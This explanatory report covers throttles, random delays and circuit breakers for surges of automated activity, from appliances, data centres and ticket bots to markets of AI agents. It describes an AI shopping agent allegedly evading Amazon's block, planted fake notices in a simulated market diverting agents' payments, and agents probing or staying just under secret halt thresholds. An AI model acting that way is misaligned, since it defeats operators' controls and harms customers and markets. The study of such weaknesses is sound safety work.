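The government wants to extend the delay to other appliances that could switch on together. The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* cover heat pumps, storage heaters, electric hot water cylinders and home batteries. They set the same default delay of up to ten minutes and require the same ability to delay for up to thirty. They also close the loophole by restoring a cancelled delay the next time the appliance runs.

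The government planned to put the regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026. Most requirements for heating appliances and batteries would apply from 31 December 2027. The manufacturers' trade body BEAMA (2026) objected in February that the rules could not work in their current form. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, asked for openness about how delays and overrides work, and pointed out that some people need predictable warmth. A ten-minute delay is unlikely to leave a house cold, but the owner may think the heat pump is broken.

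Appliances may also start together after a power cut, because everything that was running before it may restart when power returns. The government proposes that appliances should wait for a random delay before restarting, unless a person switches them on by hand. This would begin as voluntary guidance and become law from 2029. AI agents could cause a similar surge after an outage at a model provider, when thousands of them return to their unfinished tasks at the same moment.

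A company that controls many appliances remotely could also synchronise them by mistake. Under the draft rules, an appliance skips its own delay while such a company controls it directly, so the company has to stagger its instructions. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a page the UK's energy department updated in August 2026, sets out a licence for these companies. They can apply from March 2027 and will need the licence from March 2028, if Parliament agrees. The government has said the licence will require them to adjust delays without endangering the grid.

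However, the department is also preparing an exemption for companies that control appliances only for the customer's benefit and do not sell services to the grid or trade wholesale electricity. A company whose AI agents move customers' charging to the cheapest hours might qualify. If it gave a million chargers the same instruction, their responses might not be spread out by either the licence or the chargers' own delay.

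### Data centres that left the grid together

Sudden drops in demand can be as dangerous as sudden rises. On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power at almost the same time. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how this happened. It was published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids.

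At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends of the line automatically disconnected it, then tried to reconnect it three times in case the fault had cleared. The fault was still there, so the voltage in the area dipped six times, for about a twentieth of a second each time.

| Voltage dip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
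|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds after the first dip | 0 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 76.2 | 81.7 |

Data centres have batteries that take over during a voltage dip, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many data centres in the area also had a control that counted dips. After three within a minute, it switched the data centre to backup power until staff reconnected it. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

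Each control worked as intended, since repeated dips can signal a longer power cut. They acted together because their owners had chosen similar settings. The recorded times suggest that different settings would have helped. A control that waited for a fourth dip would have acted five seconds later, and one that waited for a fifth within a minute would not have acted at all. The grid company could also have delayed its later attempts to reconnect the line until more than a minute after the first dip. NERC advises grid companies to consider how data centres will react when they set these timings.

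The grid coped well in 2024. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, while operators brought down the voltage.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several other states. After a fault on another 230-kilovolt line, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused other data centres using 1,099 megawatts to disconnect too. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. PJM brought the balance of supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

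The second group was reacting to the first group's protective controls. The same thing happened in the Flash Crash, when trading firms' automatic pauses removed buyers and made prices less reliable for everyone else. Giving thousands of AI agents the same safety rule, such as "stop buying after three sharp price falls in a minute", risks repeating this.

### The regulators' response

NERC published its review in January 2025 and advised grid companies to study how much demand a fault could remove. A later survey found that most of them lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (May 2026) listed seven actions for grid companies, including installing fault recorders and working with data centres on staying connected through short voltage dips (ride-through). Companies had to report their progress by August, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking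 the actions.

Binding rules are now on the way. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave NERC until 31 December to submit standards for data centres and similar users (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). NERC's standards become enforceable in the US only after FERC approves them. The version that NERC's members voted on in October covers sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

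The first standards will not set minimum requirements for ride-through, the behaviour that failed in Virginia. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, but Texas's utility regulator approved ride-through rules for data centres in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

A random delay is more useful when data centres reconnect to the grid than when they leave it. A delay before leaving would be a poor substitute for ride-through, because computers need backup power within a fraction of a second and the grid needs the data centres to stay connected during brief faults. When they return, 1,500 megawatts of demand coming back at once would cause the same kind of jump as the car chargers. NERC recommends that grid companies agree in advance how quickly large users may reconnect.

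### When a delay would suit AI agents

Car chargers suit random delays because starting later makes almost no difference. Electricity costs the same at 12:40 as at 12:30, and it does not run out in between.

Shares are different because their price can fall while an agent waits. If delays spread the 400 agents' sales over forty minutes, the last agent sells for about as much as the first. Over only eight minutes, the same 120,000 shares arrive at 15,000 a minute, 3,000 more than buyers want, so the price keeps falling and the agents that wait longest get the worst prices. A delay long enough for 400 agents may be too short for 600, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

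Even a long delay hurts the agents' customers if the bad news is true and other traders do not have to wait, because those traders sell first and the customers sell after the price has fallen. If the news is false, the delay helps only if each agent checks the news again before acting.

Delays on bank withdrawals have to be long enough for help to arrive. Suppose again that a bank has $1.5 billion in cash, needs three hours to borrow more, and faces withdrawals of $2 billion. If random delays spread the withdrawals evenly over six hours, the bank pays out $1 billion before the loan arrives. If they spread them over two hours, the cash runs out after an hour and a half, and the quarter of withdrawals with the longest delays go unpaid. Depositors would still have the same reason to run, but the random delays would determine who went unpaid.

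A random delay also works as a lottery when there are more buyers than goods. The same number of buyers miss out, but a lottery may be fairer than a race that the fastest software always wins.

A car needs only one charger, but an agent might also shorten its delay by sending ten requests from different accounts and using whichever gets the shortest wait. With delays of up to 600 seconds, one request waits 300 seconds on average, while the quickest of ten waits about 55. To prevent this, the venue would have to give each customer a single delay, however many requests the customer's agents send, and would need a reliable way to tell customers apart.

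## Throttling automated buyers in online sales

Ticket sellers have tried for years to tell customers apart, because one reseller with a thousand accounts can look like a thousand fans. They limit requests, check identities and make buyers queue. The US company Ticketmaster's sale of tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour on 15 November 2022 severely tested these measures.

### Taylor Swift tickets, November 2022

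More than 3.5 million people registered in advance for Verified Fan, a scheme meant to keep out bots that buy tickets automatically. Ticketmaster sent codes to 1.5 million of them and put the other 2 million on a waiting list. In a statement after the sale, it said that about 40% of invited fans usually buy, and that most buy about three tickets. At those rates, the 1.5 million people with codes would be expected to buy about 1.8 million tickets.

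The codes limited who could buy, but bots and fans without codes still visited the site, which received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. Ticketmaster slowed some queues and postponed other sales. About 15% of interactions ran into problems, and some fans lost tickets from their baskets because the site failed to validate their codes. Joe Berchtold, president of the parent company Live Nation, told the Senate in January 2023 that bots had also attacked the servers that handled the codes, and that the company had paused sales.

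Slowing the queue kept the sale running, and Ticketmaster still sold over 2 million tickets that day, a record for one artist. But slowing the queue could not increase the supply of tickets, and WFTV's *Ticketmaster cancels public sale of Taylor Swift tour tickets* reported that the company then called off the sale to the general public.

It is unclear how much of the traffic came from bots, because Ticketmaster published no breakdown. The total works out at 1,000 requests per registered fan, but people who keep refreshing a page also send many requests. Ticketmaster also had a reason to blame bots, because critics quoted in KQED's *The Taylor Swift ticket fiasco is refocusing a spotlight on Ticketmaster's dominance* wanted the government to break the company up. An investor blamed bots too, as Taylor (2022) reported in *Bots helped drive Taylor Swift ticket fiasco, Ticketmaster’s largest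 shareholder says*.

Fewer than 5% of the tickets for Taylor Swift's tour had reached resale sites when Ticketmaster issued its statement, compared with 20 to 30% for sales without Verified Fan. This suggests that Verified Fan's identity checks worked. However, Ticketmaster counted the resale tickets within days of the sale, and Swift's fans may have been unusually keen to keep theirs.

### How a request limit works

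Many websites limit requests with a token bucket. Suppose each customer has a bucket that holds 10 tokens and gains 2 per second until it is full. Every attempt to load a page or buy something uses one token, and the shop refuses or delays attempts while the bucket is empty. If a customer starts with a full bucket, the shop accepts at most 10 + 2*t* attempts in *t* seconds, or 130 in the first minute. A bot that makes 1,000 attempts a second would get only 130 of its 60,000 through in that minute, while a person who clicks every few seconds would not run out of tokens.

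The limit works only if the shop can tell customers apart. If it assigns one bucket to each internet address, 200 colleagues who share an office address get 2 tokens a second between them, while a reseller who rents 1,000 addresses can make 130,000 attempts in the first minute.

A shop can also use one token bucket for all its traffic. This protects the servers no matter who sends the requests, but it doesn't make the sale fairer, because bots that send 90% of the requests get about 90% of the tokens.

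Refused programs usually try again, so the shop should make each one wait a random length of time to keep them from all returning at once. Britain's car chargers use a similar random delay.

### Queues, purchase caps and identity checks

A virtual queue keeps visitors on a simple waiting page and admits them at a rate the shop can handle. With 100,000 people waiting and 500 admitted per minute, the last person waits 200 minutes. If the shop has 20,000 tickets and each person admitted buys three, the tickets sell out after about 13 minutes. Unless the shop tells the people still in the queue that tickets have sold out, they keep waiting with no chance of buying one.

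Many queues give a random place to everyone who arrives before the sale opens. As with random delays, a reseller with many accounts still has an advantage, so shops combine queues with other measures.

| Measure | How resellers get round it | Cost to an honest buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Request limit | Many internet addresses | Errors when several people share an address |
| Virtual queue | Many places in the queue | A long wait, perhaps for nothing |
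| Purchase cap | Many accounts | No tickets for a large family or group |
| Code sent to a phone | Many phone numbers | Exclusion if the code fails or the buyer has no phone |
| Buyer's name on the ticket | Hard to get round if staff check it at the door | Trouble giving the ticket to a friend |

None of these measures has to exclude a customer's own AI agent. An agent does little harm if it takes one place in the queue and buys no more than its customer could. Puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human would block such an agent if they worked, but current AI models can solve many of them.

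A shop could also ask each agent what its customer values and match goods to buyers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Aldridge in which AI shoppers competed for ten headphone products, one unit of each. The share of shoppers who did worse than they could expect from a random draw fell from 50.3% to 15.6%. The method failed its own feasibility check when every shopper had mainstream tastes, but it worked after Aldridge replaced four of them with shoppers who had unusual tastes. It is therefore least useful when all agents want the same thing. Agents could also lie about their customers' tastes to get a better item.

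### Bot laws

In 2014 a single bot bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in New York within a minute, according to the state's attorney general. Two years later Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. The Act, which covers only event tickets, bans bypassing the controls that sellers use to enforce purchase limits and knowingly selling tickets obtained that way.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, more than four years after it became law. Three New York ticket brokers agreed to penalties of $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million, because they could not afford more. In August 2025 the FTC sued a Maryland broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Eras Tour concert. The average was fewer than six tickets per account, so each account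 could have stayed within Ticketmaster's limit of six.

There is little sign that the law deterred bots. Six years after Congress passed it, Ticketmaster reported record bot traffic. In 2023 the Australian seller Ticketek claimed to have stopped half a billion bots while four million people queued for Swift's concerts there, according to SBS's *Half a billion bots and four million people*. That would be 125 bots per person, so the figure probably counts blocked requests. Bot traffic might have grown faster without such laws, and no study seems to have compared similar sales with and without them. Either way, penalties imposed years after a sale cannot slow it while it is under way.

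### How payment systems can stop an agent

Payment companies are building ways to identify AI agents that shop for customers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations, uses cryptographically signed "mandates", as Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, note. A purchase could work like this:

1. The customer signs a mandate that lets the agent buy running shoes for up to $120 by Friday.
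2. The agent finds a pair for $105, and the shop signs a record of the basket and its price.
3. The agent passes both records on with the payment, so that the companies handling it can check whether the basket fits the mandate.

Other protocols issue payment tokens. In the system that OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced in 2025, a token works at only one shop, up to a set amount and until a set time. Visa and Mastercard run their own schemes for registering agents so that shops can recognise them.

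These systems could be used to stop automated purchases at different scales. Cancelling one token stops one purchase, and disconnecting an agent from a card stops one customer's agent. A card network could stop purchases by millions of agents at once by withdrawing its recognition of an AI company. No card network seems to have published a case of doing this in an emergency, or a test of how long it would take.

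Stopping payments would not have prevented the overload of Ticketmaster's site, because the requests that caused it came before any payment. Spending limits also don't stop many agents from buying the same item at once. If 100,000 agents may each spend $120 and all choose the same shoes, they can place $12 million of orders within minutes without any agent exceeding its limit. The shop needs a queue or a purchase cap to control such a surge, and none of these protocols seems to include a rule for who gets a scarce item.

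A signature also identifies only the agents that use one, so a shop still has to decide whether an unsigned visitor is a person or an agent. An exchange faces a similar problem when it halts only computer-placed orders.

### Amazon's attempts to block agents

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, broke both rules by shopping in customers' logged-in accounts and not identifying itself in the user-agent string, the text that tells a website what software is visiting. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding what the assistant was doing.

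Amazon had already tried to block Perplexity's AI agent. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that Perplexity got around the block with a software update within 24 hours. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string to get around the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws. A judge banned Perplexity's AI assistant from customers' Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the ban apparently never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal. The appeals court lifted it on 4 August. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (Smith, 2026), the court reasoned that it is the customer who accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the customer's computer and send back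 instructions, but never contact Amazon directly. The court limited its decision to these laws and facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (21 September 2026). No ruling on it seems to have followed.

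Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

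A shop could not wait for a court order in an emergency, since Amazon's first one took four months. A technical block is quick but works only on agents the shop can recognise. Limits on every visitor are more dependable, but they also slow people down. Shops may also misuse a power to block agents. Amazon, for example, has its own shopping agents, so banning all others also protects it from competitors.

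### Pricing programs that chase each other

Sellers' pricing software can also disrupt online sales. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each time both programs updated, prices rose by about 27%. They peaked at more than $23 million.

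At that rate, a price of $100 passes $1 million after 39 rounds. The two original programs updated about once a day, so the climb took weeks, but programs that updated every minute would need 39 minutes. Neither of the two original programs had a sensible maximum price. *Parallelism or Concession* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate purchases, recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model, which would stop such a climb.

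Limiting how often sellers may raise prices would slow the price spiral without setting a maximum price. In 2011 Austria began limiting filling stations to one price increase a day, at noon, while letting them cut prices at any time.

Pricing programs can also raise prices slowly, without an obvious fault. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German filling stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at those without. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An emergency brake would probably miss this, because nothing sudden happens. It would also miss the behaviour simulated in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), where a platform and six sellers influence an AI shopping agent through search rankings and product descriptions.

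### Emergency price caps

Many US states limit price rises during emergencies. In California, once officials declare an emergency, sellers of food, medical supplies and other essentials generally may not raise prices by more than 10%, unless their own costs have risen. The limit normally lasts 30 days, and officials can extend it. Because a person has to declare the emergency, such a law would take effect too late for a price spiral that lasts 39 minutes.

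Online shops can act quickly against overcharging. Cabral and Xu (2021) found that from mid-January to mid-March 2020, 3M face masks on Amazon cost 2.72 times as much as Amazon itself had charged in 2019. By late March, Amazon said it had removed more than half a million offers for overcharging and suspended over 3,900 US sellers. Amazon was acting to limit prices in a real emergency, but its counts do not show how much prices fell or how many masks disappeared from sale as a result.

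Suppose a shop has 1,000 masks that normally cost $10. After a health scare, customers want 5,000 at that price but only 1,000 at $30. If the law caps the price at $11, customers may still want 4,800, so 3,800 orders fail. At $30, everyone willing to pay gets a mask, but poorer customers can't afford one. The higher price also gives other sellers an incentive to bring in more masks, and a cap weakens that incentive. US price controls on petrol contributed to long queues at filling stations in the 1970s.

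AI agents could make the shortage worse by finding the last cheap masks within seconds, and resellers would gain the most from using them. A price cap therefore works better with a purchase cap and a random queue. A brief price cap also does less harm. One that lasts an hour hardly reduces supply, because nobody can deliver more masks in that time.

### Simulated markets of buying and selling agents

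Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University built Magentic Marketplace to study markets in which AI agents both buy and sell. They ran it with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, which sold restaurant meals or building work. A customer agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays. Its score is the value of the purchase minus the price, and a purchase that misses any requirement has no value.

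In tests by Bansal and colleagues, AI buying agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% in one market. Sellers in such a market gain more from answering quickly than from offering a better price. The venue could remove this advantage by collecting offers for, say, 30 seconds and releasing them together, as a stock exchange collects orders for an auction after a pause. Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

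When the number of search results rose from three to 100, agents made worse choices, and customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Limiting how many sellers an agent contacts might therefore help its customer as well as the sellers. *Parallelism or Concession* recommends such limits, along with a waiting period between contacts, because agents that negotiate with many sellers at once can flood them with messages.

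Some sellers' descriptions included a fake emergency notice about food poisoning and fraud at rival restaurants. Planted instructions like these often diverted all of the weaker models' payments to the dishonest seller, but tricks of any kind almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One false notice could therefore send many agents to the same shop at once. All these models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

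The simulated market was static. Demand never jumped, and the agents did not learn from earlier purchases. Other simulations include some pressure, but not a market-wide emergency:

- *BazaarBench* (2026) has 100 agents that buy and sell second-hand goods over 30 simulated days. In one test, an agent has to complete at least two purchases within three days on a tight budget.
- *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively* (2026) changes what 12 of 24 customers want, but at randomly chosen times over ten rounds, and only one AI seller has to respond.
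- *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tests ways to keep trade stable, such as mediation, among agents whose goods spoil by 20% each round.

No published experiment seems to have tested how a market of shopping agents handles a sudden rush with and without a throttle. The evidence on emergency use concerns older bots and human buyers, and most of it comes from the companies that ran the sales. Researchers could run such an experiment in Magentic Marketplace, since its code is public and Bansal and colleagues suggest unexpected shocks as a future test.

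## Circuit breakers proposed for markets of AI agents

Exchanges designed their trading halts for people and conventional programs. Since late 2025, researchers have proposed circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents deal with one another, and financial authorities have begun to ask whether they need something similar. Nobody appears to have used any of these designs yet, and the published ones don't specify thresholds.

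### Slowing agents before stopping them

The most detailed design comes from Google's AI laboratory. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe a market in which AI agents hire and pay one another. They worry about more than price crashes, because they think that many limited agents working together could become as capable as people at every kind of task before any single AI system does. Their circuit breaker is one of several layers of protection. Software would watch for:

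- unusual volatility;
- a rapid rise in the number of transactions between agents;
- one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, such as computing power;
- agents creating new software tools unusually fast.

The market would respond in tiers. At the lowest tier, it would raise transaction costs or limit requests for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market. At the highest, it would pause all "non-essential" activity by agents.

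A false alarm that costs each agent a few cents does less harm than one that closes the market, so the lowest tier can have a sensitive trigger. But working through the tiers takes time. If three mild steps last a minute each and have little effect, the 400 agents from the earlier examples will have sold three quarters of their shares before the full pause begins. A sudden surge would therefore have to trigger the pause directly.

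Tomašev and colleagues do not say how large a rise in transactions is too large, how long each tier lasts, or which activity is essential. An agent selling shares to pay its owner's rent might have a better claim to keep trading than one speculating, but their orders look the same. Tomašev and colleagues also assume a closed market, separated from the internet and the real financial system, whose operator can reach every agent. Robinhood customers' agents trade on the ordinary stock market, where no single operator could apply the tiers to all of them.

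*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, adopts similar tiers and focuses more on who could apply them. A company can stop the agents it runs, and a marketplace can stop agents whose owners have accepted its rules, but nobody can stop all the agents that interact on the open internet.

### Fees and delays

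Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on the economist James Tobin's proposed tax on currency trades. Agents can flood a market with requests because each one costs almost nothing, and the tax would discourage this. At a hundredth of a cent per request, an agent that sends 1,000 requests a second would pay $360 an hour.

The same tax would not slow the 400 sellers, each of which sends a single order. An agent that holds $30,000 of shares and expects them to fall by 5% would pay almost $1,500 to sell first. A tax large enough to deter it would work much like a halt, except that owners who badly needed cash could still sell. If agents could tell that the tax was about to rise, they would also hurry to sell beforehand.

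Reid and colleagues propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, an idea they credit to Hadfield and Koh (2025). They give the example of a market such as insurance, where many households use agents to find the best price. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it. The insurer raises its price in response, and the agents all switch to the next-cheapest insurer. A delay would slow this cycle and give people time to step in.

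However, a delay can make each swing larger. Suppose an insurer plans to raise its price again after gaining 5,000 customers, and 100,000 agents check prices over the next hour. If agents can switch at once, the price rises after the first 5,000, and the other 95,000 have no reason to switch. If every switch takes effect a day later, all 100,000 agents may have committed their owners before the insurer gains its first customer. The rule would therefore need to let agents recheck the price when the delay ends and withdraw.

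A fixed delay has a different weakness in share trading, where it postpones sales without spreading them out. If every order waits ten minutes, the 400 agents still sell within four minutes of one another.

### What financial authorities have proposed

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether the whole market needs a brake, similar to today's circuit breakers and kill switches, in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also raised the possibilities that markets are already resilient enough and that developers could build public policy objectives into agents' goals.

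Breeden's word "faulty" doesn't cover crashes in which no agent malfunctions. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, found in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each system works as intended, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give AI systems more authority and independence.

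The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 80% of the firms that completed it in full used agents to support decisions that people control, 46% had agents that can act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The groups overlap, and the percentages are shares of firms, not of the money that agents control.

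Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, had raised the subject in May 2024. *Monsters in the deep?* (Global Trading) reports that he warned of AI trading agents that might secretly collude or worsen volatility, and said that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets yet. If it did see a problem, it would usually speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Such conversations suit a risk that builds over months, but they are too slow to stop a four-minute sale. By November 2026 Hall was also warning that trading agents could threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

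Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected the accusation in April 2026, pointing to its scenario analysis and planned simulations of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026).

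The Bank and the FCA also run an AI Consortium of experts from finance, technology and universities, which is examining how to govern agents and hold firms accountable for them. Breeden doubts that a person could approve every action an agent takes. If that is right, a person probably could not trigger every circuit breaker in time either.

International bodies have been less specific. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading requires new or modified circuit breakers, but it set no thresholds. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, consulted on 12 practices for responsible use of AI, covering matters such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. These might help a firm avoid a failure like Knight Capital's,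 but good management inside each firm does not prevent agents at many firms from selling at the same time.

| Proposal | What sets off the brake | What the brake does | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Volatility, a surge in transactions, concentrated resources or many new tools | Fees and request limits, then a full pause | Thresholds, durations and what counts as essential |
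| Reid and colleagues | Many agents acting alike across marketplaces | Request limits or pauses, with mandatory delays at all times | Thresholds, length of delay and legal authority |
| Breeden | Faulty AI models causing a market meltdown | Limits or stops trading across the market | How to recognise a faulty model, and who decides |

### How often a price trigger would trip

A circuit breaker that reacts to volatility needs a threshold. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, for example, an order freeze begins when a share's price falls by more than three standard deviations within a minute. The standard deviation measures how much the price usually changes in a minute, so if it is 0.05%, the freeze begins after a fall of more than 0.15%.

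Suppose first that one-minute price changes are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability of a fall of more than three standard deviations is then 0.00135. A US trading day has 390 minutes, so the expected number of freezes is:

390 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.53 per share per day

An agent brake that covered 500 shares would trip about 263 times a day. At a threshold of five standard deviations, the probability for each share falls to 0.000000287, and the brake would trip about once every 18 trading days. A slightly higher threshold therefore seems to solve the problem.

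Very large changes in real prices are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution, a feature statisticians call fat tails. The last column of the table replaces the normal distribution with a fat-tailed one that has the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). Studies of US share prices over short intervals have found tails of roughly this shape.

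| Threshold, in standard deviations | Freezes per day, one share, normal | Freezes per day, 500 shares, normal | Freezes per day, 500 shares, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 263 | about 1,350 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 6 | about 600 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | about 320 |

If price changes have fat tails, raising the threshold from three to five standard deviations prevents only about three quarters of the freezes. Returning to one freeze every 18 days would require a threshold of about 90 standard deviations, or a fall of 4.5% in a minute. A threshold that high would probably miss the simulated sale after the fake headline, in which the price fell by less than 10% over four minutes.

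Ordinary price changes also vary in size during the day. If they are twice as large in the first 15 minutes as at midday, a threshold of three standard deviations, measured at midday, is only one and a half standard deviations at the opening. Even with a normal distribution, the chance of crossing it is then 6.7% a minute, or about one freeze per share before 9:45 a.m. and 500 in all.

The simple calculation also treats the day as 390 separate minutes, but a computer would probably check the latest 60 seconds repeatedly. It would then also count a fall that begins halfway through one minute and ends halfway through the next. With a check every second, normally distributed prices would trip the three-deviation trigger about four times a day per share instead of 0.53 times.

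Shares also tend to fall together, which bunches the freezes without changing their average number. There may be very few on a quiet day and hundreds within a minute after bad economic news. All agents would then have to stop trading across most of the market, though nobody had decided on a market-wide halt and other traders could carry on.

Finally, agents change the prices that the trigger measures. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, ordinary trading by DeepSeek agents tripped even the freeze set at five standard deviations hundreds of times as often as it would have if price changes were normally distributed. A designer would therefore have to set thresholds from records of real prices, separately for each type of stock and time of day, and revise them as agents do more of the trading.

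Some of these falls would be the start of a real crash, so not all the freezes would be false halts, but a price trigger cannot distinguish those falls from the others.

### Counting agents' orders

The number of agents selling at once may be a better signal. Suppose each of the 400 agents normally sells one company's shares once in ten trading days, at a random time. Together they make about one sale every ten minutes, but after the headline they make 100 a minute. A brake that trips at ten sales within a minute would act after about six seconds, when the agents had sold only 3,000 of their 120,000 shares. Independent sales would almost never trip it.

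The brake would also trip after a genuine profit warning, because counting the agents that act alike doesn't reveal whether they are wrong. A throttle therefore seems a better first response than a halt, because it lets the price adjust while limiting the damage if the news is false.

The brake also trips much later, or not at all, if nobody can count all the agents. If ten brokers serve 40 agents each, each broker receives ten sales a minute and its brake trips after about a minute, by which time the agents have sold 30,000 shares in total. If 40 brokers serve ten agents each, no broker receives more than two or three sales a minute, so none of the brakes trips.

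Reid and colleagues call this the population-scale monitoring gap. They suggest that organisations in a shared marketplace report incidents to one another and pool data on what their agents are doing. Sharing this information could also reveal a mass switch between marketplaces, which would look like an ordinary loss or gain of customers to the operator of each one.

For US shares, the necessary information exists but is held in different places. The central data processors receive trades and the best prices from every venue almost immediately, but not the customers' identities. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a database run by the exchanges and FINRA, links orders to accounts, but firms do not have to report until the next morning. AI companies can count requests from many brokers' customers but cannot follow what happens to the orders. One solution would be for each broker to tell a central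 body every few seconds how many orders agents have placed in each share. The central body would not need customers' names.

Someone could still distort the count by running many agents. Reid and colleagues note that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. One person with 88 trading agents could deliberately trip a brake set at ten sales a minute. Tomašev and colleagues would link every agent to a verified legal owner before it could enter the market, which would let the brake count owners instead of agents. No register links agents on the open internet to verified owners.

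### Secret thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues want to keep triggers secret and change them over time because they expect advanced agents to learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it. If the limit is ten sales a minute, for example, a group of agents could make nine. Reid and colleagues also recommend secrecy for brakes that protect a shared resource.

A secret threshold might also weaken the magnet effect, because agents could not calculate how close the market was to a halt. But the uncertainty might lead them to sell earlier. The episode in China cannot show which effect would be stronger, because investors there knew the threshold.

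Agents could also work out a fixed threshold by experiment. If they know it lies between 100 and 1,000 orders a minute, ten tests would find it to within one order, because each test can halve the remaining range. About half of these tests might set off a halt, so the venue would probably notice. If the venue chose a new threshold at random each day, earlier tests would be less useful.

When a venue keeps its halt rule secret, honest customers who lose money in a halt cannot check whether the venue followed the rule or acted to help itself. This is a concern when a company like Amazon both runs a marketplace and competes in it. A venue could reduce this problem by giving its rule to a regulator in advance and publishing past thresholds after a delay.

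### Agents that trade elsewhere

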